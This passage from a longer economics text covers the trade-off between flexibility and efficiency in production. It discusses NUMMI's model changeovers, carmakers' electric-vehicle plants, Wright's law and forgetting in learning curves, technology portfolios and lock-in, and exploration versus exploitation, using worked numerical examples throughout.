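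A chain can also perform worse when a firm has to fix part of its output before it knows demand. *On the performance of sparse process structures in partial postponement production systems* (Chou, Chua and Zheng, 2014) found that letting each plant make three products instead of two brought performance close to full flexibility, however much of the output the firm had to fix early.

A firm that accounts for the efficiency lost by adding products to a plant may want fewer links than standard models suggest, but not always. Fatemi-Anaraki and colleagues also let demand depend on where a product is made, since tariffs raise the price of imports. In their illustrative example, accounting for both effects sometimes made the best network less flexible and sometimes more flexible, and it improved the firm's result by up to about 3 percent. Adding a product can be worthwhile even if it slows the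 plant down, for instance if the plant is in the buyers' country.

### How one plant became good at changing

All of these models treat the cost of flexibility as given. Paul Adler, Barbara Goldoftas and David Levine challenged that in *Flexibility Versus Efficiency?* (1999), a study of the New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI) plant in Fremont, California. Toyota and GM opened NUMMI as a joint venture in 1984, in a plant that GM had closed, and hired most of the first workers from GM's old workforce. Its jobs were highly standardized, and it became one of the most productive car plants in the United States. By Abernathy's reasoning, it should have been bad at switching to new car models.

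The researchers followed two major changeovers at NUMMI, to a new small car for the 1993 model year and a new pickup truck for 1995. They interviewed workers, managers, engineers and suppliers, and compared the plant with others in the industry. They measured efficiency mainly by labour hours per vehicle, alongside quality, and flexibility by how quickly and smoothly the plant returned to full production and normal quality after a changeover. NUMMI did far better than average on both.

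They attributed this to four mechanisms:

- **Routines for changing routines.** NUMMI had standard procedures for redesigning jobs, solving problems and running a changeover, including a review afterwards to improve the next one. Much of what would have been improvisation elsewhere was familiar work.
- **Job enrichment.** Production workers and suppliers looked for improvements while they did their ordinary jobs, so the people who knew a task best helped to redesign it.
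- **Switching.** Workers also left the line for a time to work on improvements, then returned to production. They could concentrate on one kind of task at a time.
- **Partitioning.** A separate pilot team, which included experienced production workers, prepared the new model full-time while the rest of the plant went on building the old one.

These mechanisms required NUMMI to train its workers extensively, take some of its best people off the line and keep managers who would act on suggestions. They also depended on the workers' trust, because few people will help make their own jobs more efficient if they expect to lose them as a result. When sales slumped in the late 1980s, NUMMI kept surplus workers on and used the time for training and improvement projects. That was expensive in the short run, and a firm can't build such trust at short notice when it suddenly needs to change.

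NUMMI paid every year to reduce its retooling cost, which is K in the earlier example. Suppose training cuts K from 20 to 10. That reduction is worth up to 1.8 a year if the probability of change is 20 percent a year, but only 0.45 if it is 5 percent. Investing in the ability to change therefore makes most sense for firms that change often, such as carmakers, which know they will have a new model every few years.

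The study shows that one plant was both efficient and flexible, which refutes the idea that efficiency always comes at the expense of flexibility. The researchers chose NUMMI because it was exceptional, so the study is weaker evidence that other plants could copy it. NUMMI could also draw on Toyota's experience in Japan, where the company had already launched the new small car. Safety regulators cited NUMMI in 1993 for paying too little attention to physical strain on workers during the car changeover, although the plant handled this better in the truck changeover two years later.

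Both changeovers also replaced one conventional vehicle with another. NUMMI had practised that kind of change, but that did not save the plant when GM pulled out in 2009 and Toyota followed in 2010. Tesla bought the site and began making electric cars there.

### Electric cars, on their own lines or shared ones

Carmakers going electric have had to decide whether to build electric cars in dedicated plants and on dedicated platforms, or alongside petrol cars. A platform is the underbody and main components that a family of models shares. One designed for both petrol and electric cars has to leave room for an engine, an exhaust and a fuel tank as well as a large battery, which adds weight and cost. A dedicated electric platform avoids this, but the carmaker can't easily put a petrol engine in it if electric sales disappoint.

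Electric car sales did disappoint in the United States. In 2025, Congress ended a $7,500 tax credit for buyers of electric cars. GM delivered about 25,500 electric cars in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 66,501 a year earlier (Williams, 2026, *The electric car slows down, GM closes battery factories*). This 62 percent fall somewhat overstates the drop in demand, because buyers in the earlier quarter were hurrying to get the credit before it expired.

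Dedicated factories suffered quickly. The $2.3 billion battery plant that GM and the South Korean company LG Energy Solution built in Ohio stopped work in January 2026. Their joint venture laid off about 480 workers indefinitely and told another 850 that it wouldn't need them for many months, according to *How Trump’s war on EVs derailed America’s auto-factory revival* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted in Ya Libnan. By August the venture was planning to restart production, according to *Ultium Cells to restart production at Ohio battery plant* (Youd, 2026). GM is also closing a smaller battery plant near Detroit as it gives priority to petrol vehicles, Dnistran reports in *GM Is Closing Its Detroit EV Battery Plant*.

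Ford wrote off nearly $20 billion on its electric-car business in December 2025. Campbell (2025), in *'The Operating Reality Has Changed'*, attributes the decision to the even higher cost of continuing production. Honda's electric strategy also went badly, and the company is now planning a $3 billion plant in Ohio for hybrids, as Kalmowitz (2026) reports in *Honda Goes All-In On Hybrids With New $3 Billion Plant In Ohio*. A hybrid is a compromise between electric and gasoline cars, but the plant is still a large bet on one forecast of what people will buy.

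The two-plant example suggests why mixed assembly lines would have been so useful here. Many people who decide against an electric car buy a petrol car or a hybrid instead, so demand for electric cars and demand for the alternatives move in opposite directions, and flexibility helps most when that happens. Mixed assembly would have done much less for the battery plants, since they cannot switch to making engines. The write-offs are also a poor measure of what dedication cost the carmakers. They include losses that firms would have made on unwanted electric models wherever they had built them, and they leave out whatever the dedicated plants saved on each car.

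Those savings could be considerable. In August 2025, Ford announced a new platform for electric vehicles only, starting with a midsize pickup to be built in Louisville, Kentucky. Ford said the platform would use 20 percent fewer parts than a typical vehicle, need 40 percent fewer workstations and take 15 percent less time to assemble. These were projections for a vehicle Ford had not yet built. But Ford kept the platform four months later, when it took the write-off and cancelled other electric models, so it evidently still expected a dedicated design to be profitable if the vehicle was cheap enough.

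For years BMW built petrol cars, hybrids and electric cars on one line in Munich, which let it follow demand without guessing how fast drivers would switch to electric cars. In January 2024, it said that the plant would make only electric cars from the end of 2027, on a new platform designed for them. Other BMW plants would go on making petrol cars, so the company as a whole would keep some flexibility.

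## Learning by doing and the cost of dividing effort

Ford made the Model T cheaper partly through size and machinery, and partly because its workers and engineers spent nineteen years on the same car and got better at making it. Learning by doing is a fall in cost per unit as experience grows. Researchers usually measure experience by cumulative output, the number of units made since the start. Learning by doing gives a producer another reason not to divide its effort, because people often learn little about making one product from making another.

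### Wright's law

The most common model assumes that cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative output doubles. If the first unit costs c₁, then the unit that brings cumulative output to z costs

c(z) = c₁ × z^(−b).

Doubling z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate, the percentage fall in cost per doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b) (*Wright meets Markowitz*, 2017). A learning rate of 20 percent corresponds to a b of about 0.32. Economists call this formula Wright's law, after the aircraft engineer T. P. Wright. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) distinguishes the law, a hypothesis, from an experience curve, any plot of cost against cumulative output, whatever its shape. The Model T's experience curve fits the law quite well.

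Unlike learning, economies of scale depend on output per period. A workshop that makes 100 chairs a year for ten years gains nothing more from scale after the first year, because its yearly output never rises. But its cumulative output grows from 100 to 1,000, which at a 20 percent learning rate cuts the cost of a chair by a little over half. A firm that doubles its yearly output gets economies of scale at once and loses them if orders fall back, but it keeps what it has learned, at least for a while.

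### One product or two

At a 20 percent learning rate, unit cost falls by 20 percent each time cumulative output doubles. A firm that makes 64 units of one product has had six doublings, so its last unit costs 26 percent as much as its first (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). A firm that makes 32 units of each of two unrelated products has had only five doublings on each, so its last units cost 33 percent as much as the first, about a quarter more than the specialized firm's last unit.

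A firm that splits N units equally among n unrelated products has a unit cost proportional to (N/n)^(−b) instead of N^(−b), so each unit costs n^b times as much. At a 20 percent learning rate, unit cost is 25 percent higher with two products, 56 percent higher with four and 110 percent higher with ten. With two products, the increase is 11 percent at a 10 percent learning rate and 43 percent at a 30 percent rate.

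The penalty n^b does not depend on N, so a large firm faces the same percentage penalty as a small one. In contrast, a given fixed cost is a smaller share of a larger firm's costs, which is why the furniture maker in the earlier example could more easily afford a second chair design when it had twice as many buyers.

Suppose the specialist's product becomes obsolete just after the 64th unit. The specialist has to start on the other product at 100 percent of the first-unit cost, while the hedger is already down to 33 percent. This gap favors hedging, but the comparison also has to include what each firm has already spent. Suppose each firm needs to make 128 units in all, and that halfway through it becomes clear for good whether the first product will survive. The hedger then puts all its remaining production into one surviving product. The table gives total costs as multiples of the cost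 of a first unit.

| Plan | Cost of the first 64 units | Cost of all 128 units |
|---|---|---|
| One product, which survives | 23.9 | 38.7 |
| One product, obsolete after 64 units | 23.9 | 47.8 |
| Two products equally, then one survivor | 29.4 | 46.4 |

The hedger spends 3 percent less than the specialist if the first product becomes obsolete and 20 percent more if it doesn't. Specializing is therefore cheaper on average unless the chance of obsolescence is above about 84 percent. The hedger overpays on nearly all of the first 64 units, while a specialist who has to start over faces very high costs only briefly, because the eighth unit of the new product costs about half as much as the first.

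Hedging does better when more units remain to be made. With 1,000 units left instead of 64, the break-even chance falls to about two thirds. Hedging can also be worthwhile at a lower chance if the specialist would go bankrupt while relearning, for instance because experienced rivals have already lowered the price. The example assumes that the firm knows both learning curves in advance, which it rarely does.

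### Aircraft, ships and solar panels

In *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936), Wright found that the labour, materials and overheads needed for each plane fell as cumulative output rose, and engineers derived a standard "20 percent learning curve" from his estimates. According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a 1960s review, Wright's hypothesis concerned the average labour cost of all the planes made so far. Later economists usually apply the formula to the cost of the latest unit. The two can differ a lot. In the example above, the 64th unit costs 26 percent as much as the first, but the average cost of all 64 is 37 percent of the first unit's cost.

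The 20 percent figure is not universal. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* cites Armen Alchian's work on 22 types of military aircraft from the Second World War, in which the learning rate varied by type.

The war also produced the most famous case study of learning by doing. American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels with a standard design, and the labour needed for each ship fell quickly. Economists took this as a nearly pure example of learning because the yards kept building the same ship. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Peter Thompson (2001) used wartime records in the National Archives to assemble new data on the yards' equipment and the quality of their ships. The estimated rate of learning depended on whether the calculation included equipment. If a yard buys more cranes as it builds more ships, and the calculation omits the cranes, the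 gains from the cranes are wrongly attributed to experience. Thompson also found evidence that part of the measured gain came from building worse ships.

Equipment can't fully explain every case, though. At the Horndal steelworks in Sweden, output per worker-hour rose about 2 percent a year for fifteen years without new investment. Kenneth Arrow made this case well known in a 1962 article.

Solar panels have followed Wright's law for longer than most products. For more than four decades, their price has fallen by 20 percent with each doubling of the world's cumulative capacity, according to Our World in Data. In *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology*, Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2025) warn that models of power plant costs may be too simple if they use only cumulative capacity, because several other things also affect costs.

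The solar figure is for the whole world's output, but the penalty for dividing effort depends on whose experience lowers a producer's costs. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares forecasts in which all countries learn from global installations with forecasts in which each country learns only from its own. If learning is purely local, national costs are likely to diverge when some countries build faster than others. If learning is global, a small country that divides its effort between wind and solar loses very little, because most of the experience it relies on comes from elsewhere. The penalty of n^b applies only to experience that a producer has to gain itself.

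### Experience or the passage of time

A falling experience curve doesn't prove that making more units lowers the cost. If cumulative output grows by 40 percent a year and the learning rate is 20 percent, cost falls by about 10 percent a year, which could also be described without Wright's law as steady progress over time. Uneven production helps less than one might expect in telling the two explanations apart. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that cumulative output stays fairly smooth even when yearly output jumps around, because adding up the years evens out the jumps. Cause and effect can also run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

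This matters to anyone thinking of dividing their effort. If costs fall only with time, perhaps because of advances in general science, both products get cheaper however effort is divided, and making two adds no cost.

American production in the Second World War allows a better test. The armed forces ordered what they needed, so low prices did not drive demand, and output was less closely correlated with time. Experience and the passage of time each seem to account for about half of the fall in costs. If that were true of a product with an apparent learning rate of 20 percent, the rate due to experience alone would be about 11 percent, and making two products would cost 12 percent more instead of 25. The same correction would apply if new equipment accounted for half of the fall, as long as both products could use it.

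### Forgetting, and learning that partly transfers

Firms can also lose what they have learned. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple proposed a simple way to model this in 1990:

E_t = δE_{t−1} + q_{t−1}.

Here E is the firm's experience in a given month, q is its monthly output in units, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If δ is 1, experience is essentially cumulative output, as in Wright's law.

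Argote and her colleagues found evidence of rapid forgetting in wartime shipbuilding. But Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better records and estimated much less forgetting, possibly none. Data on American armoured vehicles also provide little evidence of rapid forgetting.

The evidence from the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner, is stronger. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, and its output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. Benkard obtained the labour hours for 238 of the planes. The 112th plane took about a sixth as many hours as the first, and Benkard estimated a learning rate of 30 percent up to that point. After that, the hours per plane rose, even though cumulative output was still growing.

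Benkard found that a δ of 0.96 explained both the fall and the rise. At that rate, 61 percent of the firm's experience remains after a year. Airlines bought few planes during the recession of the 1970s, and when a manufacturer lays off workers, it often can't get the same people back. Lockheed's union contract made this worse by letting senior workers move into other jobs when staffing changed, so a single opening could put as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. Benkard also tested other explanations, including a 1977 strike and the difficulty of speeding up production, but they added little. Calendar time also added little once the model allowed for forgetting.

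Because a firm forgets, it has to keep producing to maintain its skill. At a δ of 0.96 and a steady pace, experience levels off at 25 months' worth of output, where each month's gain replaces that month's loss. A firm that produces twice as fast ends up with twice the experience, so learning starts to resemble an economy of scale. Benkard calculated that building a single model at 40 planes a year instead of 20 would have cut the average labour per plane by about 13 percent.

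Having made a second product in the past is therefore not much of a hedge unless the firm keeps making it. On Benkard's estimates, a firm that stops making a plane for a year needs 36 percent more labour per plane when it starts again, and 85 percent more after two years.

Lockheed's experience also shows unusually clearly how much skill carries over to a new variant. From 1978 it built the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage, in the same plants as the standard model. Experience with one version counted for about 70 percent as much when workers built the other, so the first -500 needed about 25 percent more labour than another standard plane would have. Splitting production equally between the two versions would have kept labour per plane about 11 percent higher than building the same total of one version. With no transfer of skill, it would have been 55 percent higher. Lockheed may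 still have had good reason to build the -500, since airlines wanted more efficient planes after oil prices rose.

The F-35 fighter comes in three variants that share a basic design. The learning rate for the F-35A is around 9 percent, compared with about 14 percent for the F-22 and the Super Hornet. Dividing production among variants may partly explain the lower rate, although the planes differ in many other ways.

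The earlier example changes a good deal if the two products are related closely enough that experience with one counts 70 percent towards the other, with the learning rate still at 20 percent.

| | No transfer | 70 percent transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist's unit cost after 64 units | 26% | 26% |
| Hedger's unit cost after 64 units | 33% | 28% |
| Specialist's cost on moving to the other product | 100% | 29% |

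Hedging between related products takes little extra effort but achieves very little, because a specialist in one can move to the other almost as easily as a producer who hedges. Related products are also more likely to become obsolete together. An unrelated product gives better protection but takes much more effort to keep up.

### Too skilled to switch

Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative output lowers unit cost by the same percentage. In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962), however, Arrow argued that people learn by solving problems and that repeating the same problem soon brings sharply diminishing returns, so steady improvement requires new problems. He measured experience by cumulative investment instead of cumulative output because each new machine gives its users something more to learn.

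A new machine also makes some of their old skill useless. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, built a model of a single user who faces this trade-off. Each technology has an ideal setting, such as the temperature of a kiln, which the user doesn't know exactly and which varies somewhat at random from year to year. The user chooses a setting and loses output in proportion to the square of the error. At the end of the year, the user sees what the best setting would have been. Expected output is

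A(1 − s − x),

where A is the technology's potential, s is the variance of the random part, and x is the variance of the user's estimate of the ideal setting. An expert is someone with a small x. Each year of use increases 1/x by 1/s, so x shrinks towards zero and output approaches a ceiling of A(1 − s).

Moving to a better technology raises A, but it also raises an expert's x, because knowing the old ideal setting only partly helps predict the new one. The new variance is ax + e, where a depends on how closely the two settings are related and e is the uncertainty specific to the new technology. Users lose more expertise when they make a bigger technological leap.

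Suppose the old technology has a ceiling of 100 and the new one has a ceiling of 120 (A is 200 and 240, respectively, and s is 0.5). Let a be 0.2 and e be 0.196. A veteran has an x of 0.02 on the old technology, and a newcomer has an x of 0.25.

| User | Output with the old technology | First-year output with the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Veteran | 96 | 72 |
| Newcomer | 50 | 61 |

If both users look only at the coming year, the newcomer switches and the veteran doesn't. Another year on the old technology makes the veteran even better at it, so the veteran never switches. By the fifth year, the newcomer produces 100 and the veteran just under 97. In the same way, a new firm or a poor country can overtake an established leader because it has less expertise to lose.

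Whether the veteran is making a mistake depends on how long the new technology will be useful. If the veteran switched, yearly output would be 72, then 86, 93 and 98, and total output would catch up in the ninth year with what the veteran could have made by staying. If each year's income is worth 0.9 times as much as the previous year's, as in the first worked example, the total catches up in the twelfth year. A veteran who will retire in five years should stay with the old technology, and one with twenty years of work ahead should switch.

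Frequent change can strengthen the case for staying with the old technology. Suppose that each later year brings some chance that a third technology will make both of the others worthless. At the same discount factor, the veteran should switch only if that chance is below about 7 percent a year, or about once every fifteen years on average. In a trade that changes faster than that, an expert can be right to ignore a clearly better technology, because the new skill wouldn't stay useful long enough to justify the effort of learning it. But if the third technology threatens only the old one, the risk is a reason to switch sooner.

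A user with a long future can get stuck with an old technology by judging each switch by next year's output. Each refusal to switch then looks sensible, but if better technologies keep arriving, the leap to the newest one gets bigger each time, and the user would lose more expertise by making it. The same can happen when a manager close to retirement decides for a firm that will last for decades. A firm can often avoid this by giving the new technology to its newest workers instead of retraining its veterans. In the example, the newcomer produces more with the new technology from the first year, and the veteran can keep producing 96 with the old one in the meantime.

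## One technology or a portfolio when experience lowers cost

The earlier comparison between a specialist and a hedger assumed that the firm knew both learning curves in advance, but planners rarely do. A government that funds clean energy can't be sure how quickly solar panels or reactors will get cheaper, which is the usual reason for spreading the money. *Wright meets Markowitz* models a planner who wants low costs but dislikes risk, and who must therefore balance the benefit of spreading money against the gains from experience.

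Harry Markowitz introduced ordinary portfolio theory in 1952 as a way to find the mix of assets with the best trade-off between expected return and variance. It tends to favour diversification because the ups and downs of different assets partly cancel out. Buying more of a share doesn't improve the company's performance, so there is a single best mix, which shifts gradually as the investor's estimates change. Under Wright's law, however, investing in a technology does improve it, which can produce several quite different plans that are nearly equally good.

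### The model

The planner needs D units in the coming period and can make them with technology A, technology B or both. Each technology has a current unit cost c₀, a past cumulative output z₀, a learning exponent b and a volatility σ. If the planner makes q units with a technology, each costs

c₁ = c₀ × (z₀ / (z₀ + q))^b × e^η,

where η is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The middle factor is Wright's law, and the last one is luck. With σ at 1, a shock of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the cost by 2.7. The average and variance of the unit cost are

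E[c₁] = c₀ × (z₀ / (z₀ + q))^b × e^(σ²/2) and Var(c₁) = E[c₁]² × (e^(σ²) − 1).

The planner divides D between the technologies to minimize

E[V] + λ Var(V),

where V is the total bill and λ measures risk aversion. The basic version assumes that shocks to the two technologies are independent. If λ is zero, only the expected bill matters, and one technology gets all the production.

When D is tiny compared with z₀, the planned production adds almost nothing to experience, and the problem becomes an ordinary portfolio problem. Choosing among very mature technologies is therefore much like choosing among shares.

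### How much safety a split buys

The formulas also show how splitting production affects the planner's risk. If two identical technologies have each produced little so far compared with D, the cost of producing q units with either one is roughly proportional to q^(1−b). Splitting production equally between them therefore multiplies the expected total cost by 2^b and its variance by 2^(2b−1).

| Learning rate | Change in expected bill | Change in variance |
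|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | −50% |
| 10% | +11% | −38% |
| 20% | +25% | −22% |
| 30% | +43% | +2% |
| 40% | +67% | +39% |

Without learning, a split between two technologies halves the variance of cost without raising expected cost. At a 20 percent learning rate, the split raises expected cost by a quarter and removes less than a quarter of the variance. Above about 29 percent, it increases both expected cost and variance, because the shocks still partly cancel but now multiply higher costs. Even a very cautious planner should then pick one technology.

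The choice between one technology and a portfolio depends on which risks concern the planner. In the model, a shock makes a technology more expensive but never makes it useless. A planner who thinks one technology might fail completely has a better reason to keep a second than the planner in the model does.

### When concentration wins and when a mixture wins

In the main example in *Wright meets Markowitz*, the planner needs 2 units from two technologies, A and B, each with a current cost of 2 and a past output of 1. A has a learning exponent of 0.5 (a learning rate of 29 percent) and a volatility of 1. B has a slightly higher volatility of 1.1. Suppose B also has a higher learning exponent of 0.65 (a learning rate of 36 percent). The table applies the formulas to four plans.

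| Plan | Expected bill | Variance | Expected bill + 0.25 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All B | 3.6 | 30.3 | 11.2 |
| All A | 3.8 | 24.9 | 10.0 |
| 85% A, 15% B | 4.3 | 22.0 | 9.8 |
| Half and half | 4.7 | 22.2 | 10.2 |

A planner who cares only about expected cost should produce everything with B. At a risk aversion of 0.25, the best mix is about 85 percent A. An even split has only 11 percent less variance than using A alone, but it would have a third less if neither technology got cheaper with experience.

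Between these two cases, a more cautious planner should switch entirely from B to A, the safer technology, rather than mix them. The switch happens when λ reaches the difference in their expected bills divided by the difference in their variances, which is about 0.04 here. All-A then remains the best choice until λ exceeds about 0.14, when adding some B becomes worthwhile.

A small change in how fast one technology's cost falls can also make the best plan jump. With λ at 0.25, raising B's exponent from 0.70 to 0.72 (a learning rate of 39.3 percent instead of 38.4) moves the best plan from roughly 80 percent A to roughly 80 percent B. The graph of the planner's objective against A's share has two valleys with a low hump between them, whereas an ordinary portfolio's has one valley. As B improves, the lowest point moves from one valley to the other.

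*Wright meets Markowitz* warns that a small error in estimating the learning rate could lead a planner to choose a plan very different from the best one. But close to the jump, the two lopsided plans perform almost equally well. A planner who mistakes 0.70 for 0.72, or the reverse, does only 1 to 1.5 percent worse on the combined measure of cost and risk. An even split isn't a safe compromise, because at the jump it does slightly worse than both lopsided plans.

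Other features of the technologies can cause similar jumps. A lower starting cost or lower volatility for B favours it. Less experience with B at the same starting cost also favours it, because each new unit then adds proportionally more to that experience. If shocks tend to hit both technologies together, there is less reason to mix them.

### Demand, patience and an established rival

Total demand determines how far a technology can move down its learning curve. With B's exponent back at 0.65 and λ at 0.25, A dominates the best plan until demand reaches about 4 units, and B dominates above that.

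The effect is larger when a new technology faces an established one. In another of the paper's examples, A costs 1 and has a past output of 100, while B costs 2 and has a past output of 1. A's learning rate is 10 percent and B's is 13 percent. Leaving risk aside, making everything with B is cheaper only if the planner needs more than about 40 units, which is 40 times B's past output. So a small country acting alone might sensibly stay with A even when a large market should switch to B.

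The planner also has to be patient. Suppose it needs 30 units in each of two periods. Using B instead of A throughout costs on average about 1.3 more in the first period and saves 1.6 in the second. The paper suggests treating a period as 30 to 40 years, the lifetime of a power plant. With 35-year periods, B is the better choice only if the planner discounts the future by less than about 0.5 percent a year. More demand or a larger difference in learning rates would make B worthwhile at higher discount rates.

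In this version, the planner fixes production for both periods at the start. A real planner could see how B's cost had changed before choosing again, so the model leaves out option value. It also leaves out making a little of B to find out how fast it improves. Both omissions make a small early investment in B look worse than it is. The paper's defence is that switching technologies may be so expensive that planners are largely committed anyway.

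### When nobody plans

Individual buyers have even less reason than an impatient planner to pay for a technology's early losses, because most of the benefit goes to later buyers. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled a market of such buyers, and a version published in 1989 became the standard account of lock-in. Buyers of two types arrive in random order. Each chooses whichever technology is best at that moment and keeps it, and each purchase improves the chosen technology for later buyers.

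Suppose farmers and hauliers are choosing between two engines. At first, engine A is worth 10 to a farmer and 7.5 to a haulier, and engine B is worth 7.5 to a farmer and 10 to a haulier. Each sale of A raises its value to later buyers by 1, and each sale of B raises its value to them by 2.

If the first three buyers are farmers, they all choose A. A is then worth 10.5 to a haulier, who would get only 10 from B, so the next haulier buys A too, and so does everyone afterwards. After 50 sales, A is worth 60 to a farmer and 57.5 to a haulier. If those 50 buyers had chosen B, B would be worth 107.5 to a farmer and 110 to a haulier. Everyone would be better off with B, but no single buyer gains by switching to it.

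If the first two buyers are hauliers instead, B takes the whole market. When each new buyer is equally likely to be a farmer or a haulier, the market ends up with the worse engine one time in five. A subsidy can prevent this if it comes early. After three sales of A, a bonus of just over 0.5 would persuade a haulier to buy B. After 50 sales, the bonus would have to be more than 47.5.

Arthur notes that the two technologies can still share the market if the improvements eventually run out. *Wright meets Markowitz* cites a 1991 model by Robin Cowan in which even a planner who tests two technologies as well as possible may settle on the worse one after early bad luck with the better one.

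Historical cases that everyone accepts are hard to find. Arthur used the QWERTY keyboard as an example. Christopher Sholes arranged it in 1873 to stop the typing bars from jamming. Typists learned it, employers bought it, and it outlasted the jamming problem. August Dvorak's 1932 layout was reportedly 35 percent faster. But Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Three ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent.

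A difference that small may not justify switching. If Dvorak is 5 percent faster and takes 100 hours to learn, a typist needs about 2,000 hours of typing to recover the time. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, therefore ask whether markets make errors that people could have corrected with the knowledge they had. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, also question whether accident explains QWERTY, arguing that the layout came from deliberate design and a strategy for protecting intellectual property. The model shows that lock-in to a worse technology is possible, but QWERTY is weak evidence that it happens often or does much harm.

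### When two technologies can combine

A second technology may also be worth developing because it can be combined with the first. A hybrid car needs both a petrol engine and an electric motor, and a laptop combines microelectronics, a display and a battery. Zeppini and van den Bergh (2013) model this in *Optimal Diversity in Investments with Recombinant Innovation*, which extends van den Bergh's numerical work from 2008.

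An investor divides a fixed budget between two parent technologies, with a share x for the first. Benefits from each technology rise with investment to the power s, so s above 1 means increasing returns. The chance that the parents produce a useful combination is 4px(1 − x), which is highest, at p, when they get equal shares. A further sum, r times the parents' budget, is available for the combination. Compared with putting the whole budget into one parent, the benefits are

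x^s + (1 − x)^s + (4prx(1 − x))^s.

An even split therefore beats specialization when

pr > (1 − 2^(1−s))^(1/s).

With s at 1.2, doubling an investment multiplies its benefits by 2.3, and pr must exceed 0.18 for diversity to pay. If the sum for the combination is half the parents' budget, its chance of success must be above 36 percent. That threshold rises to 88 percent with s at 1.5, and with s at 2, even a guaranteed combination isn't enough. In a fuller version of the model, combinations become more likely as the parents grow, so an investor also needs a long enough horizon for diversity to pay.

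The condition favors diversity, though, because a specialist can't use the money set aside for the combination. If the specialist could invest that money in its one technology, specialization would win whenever s is above 1, because one large investment then earns more than the same money split up. For diversity to win, the combination would then have to be better than its parents in some way. Zeppini and van den Bergh also consider a case where the combination has higher returns to scale than either parent. An even split then eventually wins, though specialization may still be better over a short horizon.

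A government can justify diversity on these grounds only if it has reason to think that two technologies work better together, as solar panels and batteries do, and that the combination will be valuable enough to make up for slower progress on each.

### Betting on energy technologies

In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) used uncertain experience curves to forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. They simulated many possible cost paths under fixed scenarios for the world's energy system and compared the scenarios' total costs up to 2070, but did not search for the best portfolio.

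In the fast transition, these four technologies largely replace fossil fuels by around 2050. This transition has roughly an 80 percent chance of being cheaper than keeping the present system, before counting damage from climate change. The expected saving is about $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4 percent and $5 trillion at 5 percent. A slower transition saves less because the world keeps paying for fossil fuels for decades and gets the cheaper technologies later. A scenario that relies mainly on nuclear power, whose costs have not fallen with experience, costs about $25 trillion more than the present system at the 1.4 percent rate.

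The cost of the fast transition is more uncertain than the cost of the present system, but its average is low enough to make up for this. The scenarios also assume that countries keep building the planned technologies even when those turn out to be expensive. In reality, countries would switch to something cheaper, so the risk is smaller than the scenarios suggest.

These results support concentrating money on technologies that have a record of getting cheaper, but not on only one of them. Solar panels and batteries do different jobs, whereas A and B in the portfolio model are perfect substitutes. The savings also don't depend entirely on experience lowering costs, since Way and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they assumed that costs fall with time alone.

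The forecasting method has a good record on past data. Researchers used it to make about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, each using only the data available at the time, and the errors were about as large as the method predicted. Conventional energy models did much worse on solar power. In 2,905 projections for 2010 to 2020, the cost of solar systems fell by an average of 2.6 percent a year, and by less than 6 percent a year in every projection. The cost actually fell by 15 percent a year. A 2010 forecast that used a simple version of Wright's law came far closer to the 2020 cost of solar power than any conventional projection made at the time.

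The tests on past data used the amounts of each technology that people later built, so they show that the method can predict costs for a given amount of building, but not that anyone can predict that amount. The method was also less accurate for electrolysers, which have a short and volatile cost history. The fast transition relies on electrolysers to make fuel for uses that are hard to electrify, which makes that part of the plan riskier than the parts that rely on solar power or batteries.

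## Exploration and exploitation when conditions keep changing

An obvious way to deal with an unknown learning rate is to make a little of a technology and see how quickly it improves, but the portfolio model left this out. Exploration means trying alternatives to learn about them, and exploitation means using the one that now looks best. They compete for the same time and money. For example, a restaurant can't test whether a new dish will sell without taking kitchen time away from its best seller.

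When conditions change more often, existing knowledge goes out of date sooner, and so does whatever exploration turns up. The first effect seems to favor exploring more, but the second reduces what exploring is worth. Suppose a shop has room for one product, and its customers' tastes shift from time to time. After each shift, the shop can spend 400 on a trial to find out which product now sells best. Selling that product instead of one picked at random brings in an extra 20 a week until the next shift.

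| Average time between shifts | Extra income from a trial | Gain after paying for the trial | Best number of trials in 1,000 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shifts | 20,000 | 19,600 | 1 |
| 100 weeks | 2,000 | 1,600 | about 10 |
| 25 weeks | 500 | 100 | about 40 |
| 10 weeks | 200 | −200 | 0 |

The shop should run more trials as tastes shift more often, but once they shift more than once every 20 weeks on average, it should stop running trials altogether. This example assumes that the shop notices every shift at once and that its trials are always accurate. Real organizations often have to learn from ambiguous results and may not realize that anything has changed.

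### Learning from people who disagree

The trade-off became a central topic in research on organizations after *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) simulated an organization and its members learning from each other. The simulated organization has a set of official beliefs, which March called its code. In a real firm, the code would include rules, procedures and customs.

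The simulated world has 30 facts, each either true or false. Each of the 50 members starts with a random opinion, or none, on every fact, and the code starts blank. In every period, a member who disagrees with the code about a fact adopts the code's position with a fixed probability, the socialization rate. The code also learns from the members who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with it on a fact, it may switch to their view. At a medium learning rate, a majority of one changes the code half the time, and a majority of three changes it 88 percent of the time.

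Nobody in the model observes the world directly, so the organization improves only by copying members who happen to be right. Eventually everyone agrees with the code, and learning stops even if some of the shared beliefs are false.

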